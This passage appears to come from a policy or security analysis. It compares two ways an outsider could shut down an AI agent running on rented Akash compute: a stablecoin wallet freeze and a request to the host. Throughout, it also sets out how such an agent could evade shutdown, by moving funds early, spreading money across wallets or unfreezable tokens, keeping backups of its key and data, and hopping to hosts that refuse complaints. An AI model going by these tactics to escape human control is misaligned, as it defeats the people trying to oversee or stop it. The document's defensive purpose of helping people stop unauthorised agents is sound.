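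Responding to critics who say that Iran uses its tokens, Tether calls the press coverage misinformation and says it froze 99% of the Iran-linked addresses in the Blumenthal report before Chainalysis had labelled them as Iranian. That does not show that Tether was fast, since the addresses could have been active for months before either company noticed them.

### A wallet with a few hundred dollars for rent

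Tether freezes small balances. Bitquery found 1,477 frozen addresses that held some USDT but less than $1,000, about 17% of those that held anything. BlockSec counted 129 addresses that held between $100 and $1,000 in 2025, with a total of $56,115. But BlockSec thinks Tether froze most of the small wallets because they had passed money along for larger criminal networks. A wallet used only to pay for a graphics processor would probably have no such connections.

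The tenant's payments would also be too small to stand out. Juvinski and colleagues trained models to separate suspicious Ethereum wallets from normal ones, and transfers above $1,000 and above $5,000 were among the most useful signs. A tenant paying $36 a day for the $1.50-an-hour lease would stay far below both thresholds, though Tether may look for other signs.

Freezes are rare even among suspicious addresses. The same study counted about 55 million Ethereum addresses that had moved USDT or USDC by August 2025, and classed 363,887 of them as malicious or suspicious. A year later, Tether and Circle had together made fewer than 3,900 freezes on Ethereum. Even if every freeze had hit a different one of those suspicious addresses, about 99% of them would have remained unfrozen.

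The outsider could report the wallet. In the closest published example, from July 2025, an exchange customer reported a hack and Tether froze $85,877 without a court order, according to AMLBot. The frozen amount was more than 200 times the $360 that pays for 10 days of the example lease, and the customer was the victim of a theft. The wallets that Tether says it has helped freeze for US agencies held about $446,000 on average. There are no figures on how Tether responds to reports about wallets with a few hundred dollars.

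If Tether agreed to a freeze, the effect would depend on how the payer bought computing time. Suppose the wallet receives 360 USDT. If the payer converts all of it and deposits the proceeds that afternoon, a freeze the next morning blocks nothing, and the lease runs for its full 10 days. If the payer converts $36 a day, a freeze after three days blocks the remaining $252, and the lease closes soon afterwards unless other money arrives. A freeze after a week would block only $108, and Tether made about four-fifths of its 2026 freezes later than that.

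Even a very late freeze, though, could be useful against a payer with a steady income. If an agent earned 36 USDT a day and spent it all on rent for 200 days, a freeze at that point would catch at most $36 of the $7,200 that had passed through its wallet. By Bitquery's measure, more than 99% of the money would have escaped, and a theft victim would get almost nothing back. But the agent could not pay the next day's rent from that wallet, even if its customers kept sending USDT there.

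A few hundred dollars of USDC in the wallet may not justify the cost of a court order, and the order might come too late. Thanatus Kangruambutr, a Thai police officer who investigates such cases, told The National, "When we just finish writing the paperwork, the money is gone."

A mistaken freeze would cost the owner of an authorized agent little money but might cause a lot of trouble. If the freeze lasted the median time for released Ethereum addresses, $360 in USDT would be stuck for more than a year. Few owners would hire a lawyer to recover it, and most would probably give it up and pay the rent from a new wallet.

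## Money moved before a freeze and money that replaces it

A freeze fails to end a lease if the payer's money has already left the wallet, or if other money replaces it. Transfers made before a freeze are easy to measure because the ledger records them. Last-minute transfers are rare, and most of the money that leaves does so days or months before the freeze. Replacement is harder to measure but matters more for a lease, because the rent is small and the tenant has until the escrow runs out to find new funds.

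### How a transfer can beat a freeze

A freeze on Ethereum is an ordinary transaction, so it takes effect only once a block producer, the operator who assembles the next block, includes it. Block producers choose the order of transactions and usually favour those that pay them most. If the owner's transfer is processed first, the money has already left the address when the freeze takes effect.

In one case that Wu and colleagues traced, Tether's freeze had been waiting in the public queue for 22 minutes when the address's owner sent a transfer of 100,000 USDT with a higher fee. The transfer went through within 10 seconds. The freeze was stuck for more than three hours because Tether had offered a fee below the going rate. Another eight of Tether's freeze transactions failed between October 2021 and February 2024 because Tether had set their gas limits too low.

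Circle offered well above the typical fee for its freezes throughout the period that Wu and colleagues studied, and Tether's offers rose sharply from the second half of 2023. Since the winter of 2024–25, both companies have also sent some freezes to block producers privately, so that the target can't see them waiting. These steps make a freeze more likely to succeed, but it still has to get into a block before the target's transfer does.

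### Addresses that were empty when frozen

To find out how often owners move money before a freeze, Wu and colleagues collected every freeze of USDT and USDC on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. They excluded freezes that the issuer later reversed and those in which Tether was only replacing misdirected tokens. They also excluded shared addresses, such as those of exchanges, and addresses that had never received the token. The owners of the remaining addresses had money to move and could have moved it.

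| | USDT | USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen addresses before filtering | 2,418 | 341 |
| Addresses after filtering | 1,990 | 123 |
| Empty when frozen | 146 (7.3%) | 23 (18.7%) |
| Held less than $1,000 but not empty | 250 (12.6%) | 7 (5.7%) |
| Total caught by the freezes | $1.41 billion | $108 million |

Wu and colleagues treat the shares of empty addresses as minimums. They are minimums for money that had already left, but they may overstate evasion, since an owner may have spent the money normally before hearing of any investigation.

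The timing of the transfers gives a better idea of what happened. Wu and colleagues grouped transfers that followed one another within 107 seconds and kept the groups that moved at least $1,000 and at least a tenth of the money available. The table shows the results for USDT in the 88 days before a freeze.

| Time before the freeze | Groups of transfers | Addresses | Money moved |
|---|---|---|---|
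| Up to 4 minutes | 9 | 9 | $25.7 million |
| 4 minutes to 26.5 hours | 494 | 222 | $150.9 million |
| 26.5 hours to 88 days | 6,232 | 517 | $1.55 billion |

About 90% of the money left more than a day before the freeze, too early for the order of transactions within a block to matter. The nine close races had a median of $3.8 million, compared with less than $70,000 in each of the longer periods. None of the nine involved USDC.

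Wu and colleagues call all these groups evasion, which is too strong for the earlier ones. A business that paid its suppliers a month before an unexpected freeze would meet their definition. Only 38% of the groups in the whole data set moved at least 90% of the available money. In the rest, the owner left more than 10% behind, which is odd for someone who expects a freeze.

Money that leaves before a freeze may still be frozen elsewhere. Wu and colleagues could identify the recipients of only 12% of the $4.05 billion that left these addresses, but about two-thirds of that 12% went to exchanges that comply with financial regulations. Such an exchange normally knows who its customers are and can freeze their money, so an outsider who is too late to ask Tether for a freeze might still be able to ask the exchange.

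BlockSec gives a much higher share of empty addresses, 33.7%, but it counted every address that Tether froze in 2025 on Ethereum and Tron, including ones that had never held USDT and ones that Tether later released. BlockSec suggests that Tether freezes empty addresses because they are part of the record of an investigation, and to prevent anyone from using them again.

Filtering alone can't explain the gap between the two figures. Even if every USDT address that Wu and colleagues removed had been empty, their share would have been only 24%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the period or blockchain studied. Tron is a likely cause, since 84% of BlockSec's addresses were on it, and Bitquery found that frozen Tron addresses had less of their money left than Ethereum ones at every stage.

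A tenant's payments would hardly appear in any of these figures. A payer who converts $360 into AKT and deposits the proceeds empties the wallet just as a thief expecting a freeze would, but the amount is below the $1,000 threshold.

### The delay between Tether's signatures

Money can also leave between the first signature on a Tether freeze, which is public, and the last. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals*, a summary of an investigation from May 2025, reports that more than $78 million moved during these delays on Tron and Ethereum combined. It highlights one delay of 44 minutes.

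Wu and colleagues measured the same gap on Ethereum alone. They found 116 groups of transfers that moved $73.7 million, with a median delay of 5.3 hours. The two totals probably overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The Ethereum figure equals about 5% of the USDT that the studied freezes caught, so the delay is a real but fairly small weakness.

Tether replied that requiring several signatures prevents any one person from freezing an account. That explains why a second signer is necessary, but not why the second signature should take hours. Tether could also collect the signatures privately and then send a single transaction, which would keep the safeguard without warning the owner.

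Circle's contract already needs only one transaction to freeze an address, so it has no comparable gap, yet a larger share of its frozen addresses were empty. The evidence is weak because the sample has only 123 USDC addresses, but it suggests that the time before a company decides to freeze matters more than the time it takes to carry out the decision. Circle usually waits for a legal order, and an owner may learn of the case or simply spend the money in the meantime.

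### A model of the race

Wu and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the race between an issuer trying to freeze funds and an owner trying to move them. Both learn from the same public event, such as a sanctions announcement, that a freeze is likely. Each decides whether to compete and how much to offer block producers for priority. A higher offer improves the chance of winning. The issuer pays its offer even if it loses, while the owner pays only if the transfer succeeds. Both also pay a fixed cost to compete.

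The model assumes that the issuer and the owner can reach the same block producers, and that the issuer would lose at least twice the balance if the owner moved the money before the freeze. The second assumption is based on US sanctions law, which caps civil penalties at a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

Under these assumptions, the issuer wins more than half the time. Heavier penalties bring its chance of winning closer to 100%, but they also raise the cost of the race without limit. For example, say an address holds $1 million and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total offered. If an escape would cost the issuer $2 million, the issuer offers about $490,000, the owner offers about $360,000, and the issuer wins 57% of the time. If an escape would cost the issuer $10 million, it wins 79% of the time but spends about $1.66 million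 to freeze $1 million.

The data show no spending close to a third of the balance. Among owners who sent their transfers privately, the top tenth paid at least three times the typical fee for the block. The model is better read as a warning about what could happen if penalties rise and more owners learn to compete than as a description of freezes so far.

Wu and colleagues' model suggests that the owner of a small wallet has little reason to race a freeze. With $360 at stake and the lowest penalty the model allows, the owner would gain about $98 on average, before the fixed cost of taking part. Wu and colleagues expect small owners to share that cost by paying specialists to move the money for them. A tenant that has already deposited its rent doesn't need to race the freeze or pay a specialist.

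### New wallets, other payers and other tokens

A freeze applies to an address, not to its owner. Anyone can create a new, unfrozen address for free. The owner loses the use of the old balance but can still spend any money that reaches the new address. Whoever wants the workload stopped must then find that address and make the case to the issuer again.

The replacement money could also come from another payer, since several wallets can fund one escrow account. It could be in a token that no issuer can freeze, such as AKT. The example lease needs a total of $36 a day, and the tenant doesn't need the first payment until the existing deposit runs out. If that deposit covers 10 days after the freeze, a supporter who hears of the freeze a week later still has time to keep the workload running.

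Replacing frozen money is harder for an agent that relies on customer payments. It has to give them a new address, and some may keep paying the old one. Others may stop paying once they learn that an issuer has frozen the agent's wallet.

Freeze data can't show how often owners replace their money, because the ledger links a new address to the owner of a frozen one only if money passes between the two addresses. The best evidence comes from cases where investigators followed an organisation after its payments stopped.

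### Garantex and its successor

Garantex was a cryptocurrency exchange that operated from Moscow. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022 for handling ransomware payments and other criminal money, but it stayed open for almost three more years. On 6 March 2025, Garantex announced that Tether had blocked wallets holding more than 2.5 billion roubles ($28 million), and it suspended all its services, according to Reuters' *Sanctioned Russian crypto exchange suspends services, Tether blocks* (2025).

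Tether's freeze was only one reason for the suspension. According to the law firm Willkie's (2025) summary of the Treasury's account, US, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's web domain that same day and froze more than $26 million. This was probably much the same money that Garantex said Tether had blocked. The next day, the US Justice Department unsealed charges against two of the exchange's executives. We therefore can't tell from this case whether a freeze alone would have interrupted the business.

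The interruption was short. TRM Labs' *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token* reports that a replacement exchange, Grinex, was incorporated in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024. Crystal Intelligence found that its website went live on 10 March, four days after the authorities shut Garantex's domain. According to Global Ledger, Grinex had received more than $29 million by mid-March, slightly more than Tether had blocked.

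Grinex replaced much of the USDT frozen at Garantex by crediting customers with the same value in A7A5, a rouble-pegged token issued by a Kyrgyz company and outside Tether's control. TRM Labs found that Garantex's wallets had begun moving money into A7A5 in January, weeks before the freeze.

Grinex later moved billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025). The Treasury sanctioned Grinex and the company that issues A7A5 in August 2025. A senior Treasury official said at the time that Garantex was still playing a crucial role in cybercrime through its successor, according to The Record's *US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex*.

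Grinex suspended operations in April 2026 after thieves took more than a billion roubles from its users. CryptoPotato's *Garantex Successor Grinex Collapses Days After Coordinated Wallet Exploit* puts the loss at 13.74 million USDT, about half of what Tether had blocked at Garantex. In The Insider's *Sanctioned Russia-linked crypto exchange Grinex says over $10 million stolen in cyberattack*, Grinex complains of sanctions and blocked wallets since its launch, but it had operated for 13 months despite them.

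An agent that rents a single machine would be in a weaker position than Garantex. Garantex had staff, customers and months to prepare, and the network behind A7A5 included a sanctioned Russian bank. Garantex could also compensate people with credits in a new token, which they had reason to accept because they would otherwise get nothing. A tenant on Akash can't do this, because it needs money that someone will exchange for AKT or ACT.

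The agent has an advantage because it needs so little money. Tether blocked $28 million at Garantex, enough to pay for the example lease for more than 2,000 years. An organisation that loses that much has to find a new way of doing business, but an agent whose $252 is frozen only has to replace that amount.

### Payment cut-offs against spam sellers

Research on spam gives a more hopeful view of cutting off money. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, examined each step in how spam made money, from the email to the delivery of the goods. They bought from a sample of advertised sites selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and software, and recorded which banks received the payments.

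Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods in the study, according to a passage quoted on the blog Innovation Principles (2011). One Azerbaijani bank handled over 60% of the purchases, according to the researchers' project page on the site of the Berkeley research centre ICIR. Sellers had few alternatives, because only Visa and Mastercard reached enough Western customers and few banks would knowingly accept such business.

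Levchenko and colleagues suggested that the card networks could refuse to settle payments to the bank accounts of known spammers. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* points out that this would raise civil liberties questions, but that similar restrictions already applied to some online gambling. The Levchenko study measured how concentrated the banks were but did not cut any sellers off, so on its own it is stronger evidence that the banks are a good target than that refusing payments would work.

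Savage (2013) explains in *Spamwars* that the researchers looked for the step where an intervention would hurt profits most and where the seller would find it hardest to switch to an alternative. Banks fit both criteria well. A stablecoin wallet fits the second poorly, because its owner can replace it in moments without anyone's approval, whereas a spam seller needed a bank willing to accept it as a customer.

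The analogy also fails because the proposed cut-off would have stopped sellers from receiving money, whereas freezing a payer's wallet stops a customer from paying. A spam seller needed payments from thousands of customers, nearly all of whom used the same two card networks, so blocking a few bank accounts would have stopped most of its income. In a lease, the seller is the host, which can still receive rent from anyone after a wallet is frozen, so the tenant needs only one source of money that still works.

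The equivalent measure on Akash would be to stop hosts from converting their rent into ordinary money. That would put pressure on hosts, but it would also hurt all their other tenants. It could target a single workload only if the host were running no others.

Profit also matters less to a tenant than to a seller. In Savage's figures, a spam-selling programme's profit is about 16% of revenue, so a seller might give up if taking payments became much more expensive. An agent that wants to keep running can do so without a profit as long as it covers the rent.

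The spam research is more relevant to an agent that earns its rent by selling something. If its customers pay by card or through a freelance marketplace, the agent depends on companies that can close its account, and it may struggle to open another if they check identities. The comparison is much less helpful if customers pay in cryptocurrency, because the agent then needs no bank. An outsider should therefore find out where the agent's income comes from as well as which wallet pays for its machines.

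### When a freeze does end a lease

How long a tenant can continue after a freeze depends on three amounts besides the rent. These are the money already in escrow, any other money the tenant can use, and any new income that reaches an unfrozen wallet:

days left = (escrow balance + other usable money) ÷ (daily rent − daily income)

The formula applies only if the income is less than the rent. Otherwise, the tenant can continue indefinitely. The table shows the results for the lease at $36 a day, with $180 in escrow when the issuer freezes the payer's wallet.

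| Other usable money | New income per day | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 |
| $252 | None | 12 |
| None | $18 | 10 |
| None | $36 or more | No limit |

The host's withdrawal period can lengthen each of the first three results by up to about a day. The money also has to arrive in time for each top-up, so a tenant with irregular income could run out sooner.

A freeze therefore works best when all of a tenant's money comes from one wallet, which holds it in a stablecoin and tops up the lease in small amounts. An agent living on a fixed sum that it stole or received once would fit this description if it had not split the money among several wallets or exchanged it for AKT, and its lease would end within days of the freeze. An agent with paying customers or supporters could survive any number of freezes, as could one that had prepaid for three months and needed no more time.

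Before a freeze, an outsider can see on the ledger which wallets have funded the lease, but not whether their owners have other wallets or whether someone else would fund the lease if they couldn't. Even a wallet that has made every deposit may not be the only available source of money.

These conditions are easiest to meet when a known person funds the agent from a single wallet, but then the outsider can also ask that person to stop the agent, or take them to court. When nobody knows who is behind the agent, the outsider needs a freeze more but is less able to tell whether it will be enough. Even if the ledger later shows that the lease closed for lack of funds, the same software may already be running under a new tenant address, with a deposit from a wallet that nobody has linked to it.

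## Asking the host, and how the two routes compare

The host can stop a workload in minutes, however much money the tenant has deposited, so asking the host is usually quicker than a freeze. But the host has to agree, and the tenant keeps its money and can move to another host. Since June 2026, an Akash lease can require up to 30 days' notice from the host, in which case waiting for the money to run out may be quicker.

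### How a host closes a lease

Under Akash Network's current instructions, the host ends a lease by closing its bid, the offer it made in the auction. The host signs and sends a transaction that identifies the tenant and the deployment and gives a reason code. The tenant doesn't have to approve it. The host's software then removes the containers, and the host checks that they are gone.

The host can choose from four reason codes:

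- 10000: the workload or its environment is unstable
- 10001: the host is retiring the hardware
- 10002: unspecified
- 10003: the tenant did not send its instructions in time

None of the reason codes covers abuse, a complaint or a court order. A host that removed a workload for one of these reasons would probably enter 10002, so other hosts could not tell from the ledger that the tenant had caused trouble.

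Akash's documents conflict on whether the unspent deposit stays in escrow after the host closes its bid. *Provider Lease Management* indicates that it does, and AEP-82, a change to the lease rules that Akash Network completed in June 2026, is consistent with this. When the bid closes, the chain closes the lease and the host's payment record, and it pauses the tenant's group of containers. The tenant can put the group up for auction again with one transaction. Because the escrow account stays open, the same deposit can apparently pay the next host.

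The pause gives the outsider a small advantage, because the workload can't move until someone or something with the tenant's key reopens the bidding. An agent that kept its only copy of the key on the host's machine could not reopen it, and its deposit would sit unused in escrow. An agent with a second copy of itself running elsewhere could be back within minutes.

### The reclamation window

AEP-82 also introduced the reclamation window, a notice period for hosts that want to end a lease. It came into force with an upgrade that Polkachu's *Prop 328* scheduled for 11 June 2026. Akash designed it for planned maintenance and for hosts that are retiring hardware, so that tenants have time to move. It works as follows:

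1. The tenant may state a minimum notice period when it creates its deployment. The minimum must be between one hour and 30 days, though AKT holders can vote to change these limits.
2. Hosts bid. The chain rejects any bid that offers no window or one shorter than the tenant's minimum.
3. The lease records the window in the winning bid, which can be longer than the tenant asked for.
4. A host that wants to end the lease sends a transaction to start the window. The chain records the deadline and announces it publicly.
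5. Until the deadline, the chain rejects any attempt by the host to close the lease. The tenant keeps paying full rent but can leave at any time.
6. After the deadline, either side can close the lease.

Suppose a tenant requires 24 hours and accepts a bid that offers 48. If the host starts the window at noon on Monday, it can't close the lease until noon on Wednesday. At $36 a day, the tenant pays $72 for those two days. In that time, it can rent a second machine, copy its data across and then close the old lease, without losing data or running time. The specification makes no exception for abuse or court orders.

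If the escrow account closes for lack of funds, the chain closes the lease immediately, even if weeks of the notice period remain. Akash designed it this way, reasoning that notice is pointless once the tenant can't pay. A tenant with a 30-day notice period but only $72 in escrow has about two days' protection unless it adds money.

Akash Network's *Reclamation*, a guide for hosts, explains that hosts offer no notice window by default. A host that turns the feature on offers the same window in every bid, so a tenant that wants 30 days' notice must find a host willing to promise 30 days to everyone. It is unclear how many do. A host can still immediately close any lease without a window, including every lease from before the upgrade.

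Hosts that offer a window may also have trouble using it. Version 0.1.1 of Akash's command-line program can't send the transaction that starts the window, and Akash advises hosts to offer one only if they have another way to send it. A host that ignored this advice could not start the window, so the chain would reject its attempts to close the lease.

### Switching off the machine

The host controls the Kubernetes system that runs the containers and can delete them, disconnect them from the internet or turn off the power, even if the chain rejects its transaction. AEP-82 sets no penalty for a host that does this during a reclamation window.

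The ledger would then show an open lease for a workload that no longer exists. Rent accrues with each block whether or not the workload is running, so the host would keep earning it until the tenant closed the lease or the escrow ran out. An authorized tenant could accuse the host of breaking its promise and charging for nothing. To avoid this, the host could return the rent or ask the tenant to close the lease.

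An outsider with an urgent case should therefore ask the host to disconnect the workload first and deal with the lease afterwards. A court could order the same thing. Waiting for the window makes sense when the complaint is doubtful, because it gives a legitimate tenant time to answer or move its data.

The host can also look into the complaint before acting. In one of Akash Network's examples, the host looks up a workload's record, which lists its memory, its open ports and the name of its container image (the packaged program). The image in the example is a Super Mario game. An agent could run from an image with an ordinary name and download the rest of its software later, so a harmless-looking record is only weak evidence that the workload is harmless.

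### Finding someone to ask

The outsider starts with the host's blockchain address, which is part of the lease. A host's public record includes the web address of its machines and can include an email address, a website and a region. The email and website fields are blank in the example from Akash's older guide. The outsider can still look up which company's network the web address belongs to and send the complaint to that company.

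That company may not be the host. *Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) reports an interview with a firm that rents all its servers and receives complaints only when its supplier forwards them. A small Akash host in a rented data centre would be in a similar position.

Suppliers can put pressure on a host to act. Advin Servers, a small hosting company, gives customers 24 hours to respond to a complaint and suspends the server if they don't. According to its policy, updated in August 2026, the company has promised the firms that lend it internet addresses to act within a certain time. An Akash host that rented its machines from such a company would risk losing them if it ignored a complaint, and the host's other tenants would then lose their workloads.

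### How often hosting companies act on complaints

Stivala and colleagues interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries between August 2024 and June 2025. Eight of the firms sold virtual private servers, which are rented shares of a machine and the closest equivalent to an Akash lease. Almost all interviewees said they would act on evidence of ongoing malicious activity, such as phishing or spreading malware. They were much less willing to act on warnings about security holes that criminals might use later, which they considered the customer's problem.

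Few of the companies had a formal procedure, so whoever read the message often made the decision. Most interviewees cared more about evidence, such as logs, than about the sender, but they dealt promptly with complaints from established security companies and were sometimes suspicious of strangers. In earlier experiments that the study reviews, recipients fixed an average of 20–30% of the security holes researchers reported. That range probably understates how often hosts remove active abuse.

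The best measurement of whether complaints work comes from *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024). The researchers had found about 800,000 PDF files that lured people into clicking harmful links. The files were hosted on roughly 17,700 domains, which the researchers divided into two groups. In December 2022, they reported one group to 1,522 contacts, three times over 30 days, and did not report the other, for comparison.

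After 30 days, 29.6% of the files in the reported group were offline, compared with 6.1% in the other group, so complaints raised the share offline by about 23 percentage points. Many of the files went offline in the first few days. Only 21% of the contacts removed everything, including files the reports had not listed, and at least 257 never received the message. One recipient replied to all three emails, insisting that the files were harmless. Criminals kept uploading new files to the same domains.

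Other studies measured how quickly phishing sites disappear. *Evaluating the effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* (2021) found that about 31% of publicly reported web addresses were still active after a week. Among sites on free hosting services, 53 reports received a reply from a company, and those sites disappeared after a median of 319 minutes, just over five hours. That is probably faster than usual, because a company that replies has at least read the report. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022), even Wix, the service with the best record, removed only 64.55% of the phishing sites.

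A quick removal can have a cause other than the complaint. For *INFERMAL* (2025), researchers reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars, the companies that sell domain names. The reported domains lasted 70 minutes on average, and the unreported ones 61. The researchers suggest that registrars already subscribe to lists of phishing sites or were receiving other people's complaints. A registrar can disable a name but can't stop the machine behind it, so these times are weak evidence of how quickly a host would remove a workload.

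### How far this applies to marketplace hosts

None of these studies covers a compute marketplace, and a complaint about an AI agent is harder to support than one about a phishing site. Anyone can visit a phishing site and see what is wrong with it, and registrars can subscribe to lists of known ones. An agent that pays its rent may do nothing that outsiders can see. If it attacks other computers, the host will receive familiar evidence, such as attack logs. But if it is only running without permission, the outsider has to prove who was entitled to give permission.

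The host also has more to lose. Stivala and colleagues found that low fees discouraged companies from spending time on customers' problems. The example lease brings in about $1,080 a month. That would justify an hour's investigation, but it also gives the host a reason to keep the tenant.

On the other hand, if a lease has no window, an Akash host can end it without giving a real reason and keep the rent already earned. The host loses very little if it has other customers waiting. A host that receives good evidence and answers to a supplier might well act within a day, but no measurement supports that figure.

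Hosts have few tools for refusing a workload in advance. Moore notes that hosts can block specific container images, but the tenant doesn't reveal the image until after the lease begins. An agent could also rename the software. A shared blocklist would help hosts warn one another. Murty (2024), in *Provider Content Moderation*, proposed a community database, sorted by region, of applications that hosts might want to refuse. The proposal is still a draft, with completion estimated for the end of 2026.

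### When the host refuses

Some hosts profit from ignoring complaints. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* describes "bulletproof" hosts, which sell criminals servers meant to withstand police action. On 1 July 2025, the department announced sanctions against one of these hosts, Aeza Group, as well as two affiliated companies and four of Aeza's leaders. The sanctions froze Aeza's assets in the United States and banned Americans from doing business with it.

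Aeza began moving in less than three weeks. The security company Silent Push found that a new network, run by the company Hypercore, was created on 10 July. By 20 July, ranges of internet addresses were moving to it from Aeza, and it already had more than 2,100 addresses. A transfer like this changes which network carries the traffic, but customers' programs can stay on the same machines.

Recorded Future (2025) reported that four months after the sanctions, the German company aurologic was still a main carrier of internet traffic for Aeza International, which was under both US and British sanctions. Aurologic's representative had argued that a different Aeza company was not its customer, that there were few complaints and that aurologic complied with German law.

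Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) reports that the United States sanctioned Hypercore in November as a front for Aeza, on the same day it joined Britain and Australia in sanctioning Media Land, another bulletproof host. According to Security Affairs' *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops*, US authorities also sanctioned a man for creating front companies and payment channels to hide Aeza's business, so Aeza had evidently found other ways to be paid.

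Physical seizure was more effective against Stark Industries, a host that the European Union sanctioned in May 2025. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* reports that Stark moved its infrastructure before the sanctions. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) traced its business to a new brand under the Dutch company WorkTitans. A year after the sanctions, Dutch investigators raided two data centres, shut down 800 servers and arrested two men, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*. The investigators suspected WorkTitans and another company, MIRhosting, of breaking the sanctions by renting servers to people on the sanctions list.

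The sanctions mattered because they made it a crime to supply Stark, but the servers stayed online until someone went to the data centres. A seizure would also end an Akash lease in practice, regardless of any window or deposit. But it requires a known location, a suspected offence and police willing to act, and it also cuts off every other customer on the same machines.

Most Akash hosts probably don't resemble Aeza, which built a business on protecting criminals. But anyone with a suitable server can become a host, so a similar company could join. An agent that had lost a few leases to complaints would have good reason to look for such a host.

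### Timing the two routes

The funding route has four steps, and the total time is:

time to end the lease = time to find the payer + time to obtain the freeze + runway + wait for the host's next withdrawal

The runway here is the time the deposit will last when the freeze takes effect. For the host route, the total is:

time to end the lease = time to find the host + time to persuade it + reclamation window

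The following comparison uses the $36-a-day lease with either two days' rent ($72) or 30 days' rent ($1,080) in escrow.

| Step | Time used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Find the payer's wallet | 1 day | Assumed |
| Obtain a fast freeze | 1 hour | Measured, after the Binance theft |
| Obtain a slow freeze | 7 days | Assumed |
| Use up the deposit | 2 or 30 days | Calculated from the deposit and rent |
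| Wait for the host's next withdrawal | Up to 1 day | Default in an older Akash document |
| Find the host | 1 day | Assumed |
| Persuade the host to act | 1 day | Assumed, using Advin Servers' deadline |
| Reclamation window | None, 1 day or 30 days | Chosen for the example |

The comparison also assumes that the payer keeps the escrow topped up to the full $72 or $1,080 until the freeze, and that no other money arrives afterward. In a real case, the outsider could read the balance, rent and window from the ledger and would have to estimate only the rest.

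| Route | $72 prepaid | $1,080 prepaid |
|---|---|---|
| Fast freeze | 3 to 4 days | 31 to 32 days |
| Slow freeze | 10 to 11 days | 38 to 39 days |
| Host, no window | 2 days | 2 days |
| Host, 1-day window | 3 days | 3 days |
| Host, 30-day window | 32 days | 32 days |

With no window, a willing host is faster in both cases, because the tenant's deposit can keep the lease running after a freeze but can't stop the host from ending it. The host is faster by a day or two when the deposit is small and the freeze is fast, and by at least 29 days when the tenant has prepaid for a month.

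A 30-day window reverses the result for the small deposit. The freeze then ends the lease in three or four days, while the host has to wait more than a month. With the times used here, a fast freeze ends the lease sooner than the host can whenever the window is at least an hour longer than the runway. For a slow freeze, the window must be about a week longer. If the host is willing to disconnect the machine, the workload stops after two days, whatever the window.

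The one-hour freeze is the most doubtful assumption. Tether and Circle acted that quickly after the theft from Binance, a major exchange, but they are unlikely to do so for a wallet that pays for one machine. One day to persuade a host is also optimistic, because most of the reported PDF files were still online after 30 days. If both the issuer and the host take a week, the host route takes eight days without a window, compared with 10 to 11 days for the freeze with the small deposit.

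If the payer instead made a single deposit of $1,080 on the day the outsider started looking, the lease would end after 30 or 31 days whether the freeze was fast or slow. A freeze could prevent a second month but could not shorten the first.

### A tenant that keeps moving

The times for the host route are for stopping a single lease. A tenant that finds a new host can be running again about three minutes after it reopens the bidding. If the outsider needs two days to stop each new lease, the workload is offline about 0.1% of the time. An agent that spent two hours downloading its weights after each move would still be running about 96% of the time.

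The tenant pays only while it has a lease, so the interruptions don't use up its money. If the outsider closes a lease every two days, a deposit of $1,080 still buys 30 days of computing, spread over 15 hosts. A tenant with regular income could continue indefinitely.

The agent also needs to find only one host that refuses. If 90% of hosts would agree to remove the workload and the agent chose among them at random, the first to refuse would be, on average, the tenth it tried. At two days for each of the nine that agreed, the agent would reach that host after 18 days. If only 30% would agree, it would usually find a refusal at its first or second host. These percentages are illustrative, and real hosts would also differ in price and hardware. An agent that needed a rare type of processor would have fewer hosts to choose from, so the outsider might be able to persuade all of them.

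Asking hosts therefore works best against a tenant that can't move without help, such as an agent with no backup of its key or data, or one whose owner has stopped paying attention. A capable agent with a copy elsewhere can resume soon after each closure.

### What each route needs and whom it harms

To get a freeze, the outsider has to find the payer's wallet, which must hold a stablecoin, and give Tether or Circle sufficient grounds to act. Asking the host requires finding the host and convincing it. The host is usually easier to find than the wallet because the lease identifies the host, while the money may have come through other wallets or a card company. The host is also easier to convince than Tether or Circle, since it can act without a court order or an identified victim.

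If the outsider has made a mistake, a freeze can lock up everything the payer holds in that token at that address, possibly for more than a year, and that might include money for wages or unrelated leases. If the mistake leads the host to close an authorized tenant's lease, the tenant suffers an interruption and may lose its local data, but it keeps its unspent rent. If the outsider complains to the host's supplier and the supplier cuts off the host's machines, the host's other tenants lose service too.

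A freeze has an advantage over asking the hosts if the agent runs several copies. If one wallet pays for five copies on five hosts, a single freeze stops every top-up. With two days' rent in each escrow account, all five leases end within about three days. To end the leases through the hosts, the outsider would need all five to agree, though it could ask them all at the same time.

Neither route stops copies that are paid for from another wallet or that run on stolen computers. A host could help find them by saving the container's files and logs before removing the workload, since these might show which other machines the agent contacted. A freeze produces no such evidence, although the failed payments may show the outsider which leases depended on the wallet.

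### Using both together

A freeze and a closure make up for each other's main weakness. A closure stops the workload quickly but leaves the tenant with money for another host. A freeze takes longer to have any effect but limits how many more hosts the tenant can pay.

Suppose the outsider starts both routes at once against the lease with $72 in escrow. Under the times above, the freeze takes effect after 25 hours, and the host closes the lease 23 hours later. By then the tenant has spent $34.50 and has $37.50 left, enough for 25 hours on another host. The tenant can therefore keep computing for almost as long as without the closure, but the closure has interrupted the workload and probably destroyed any data stored only on the first machine.

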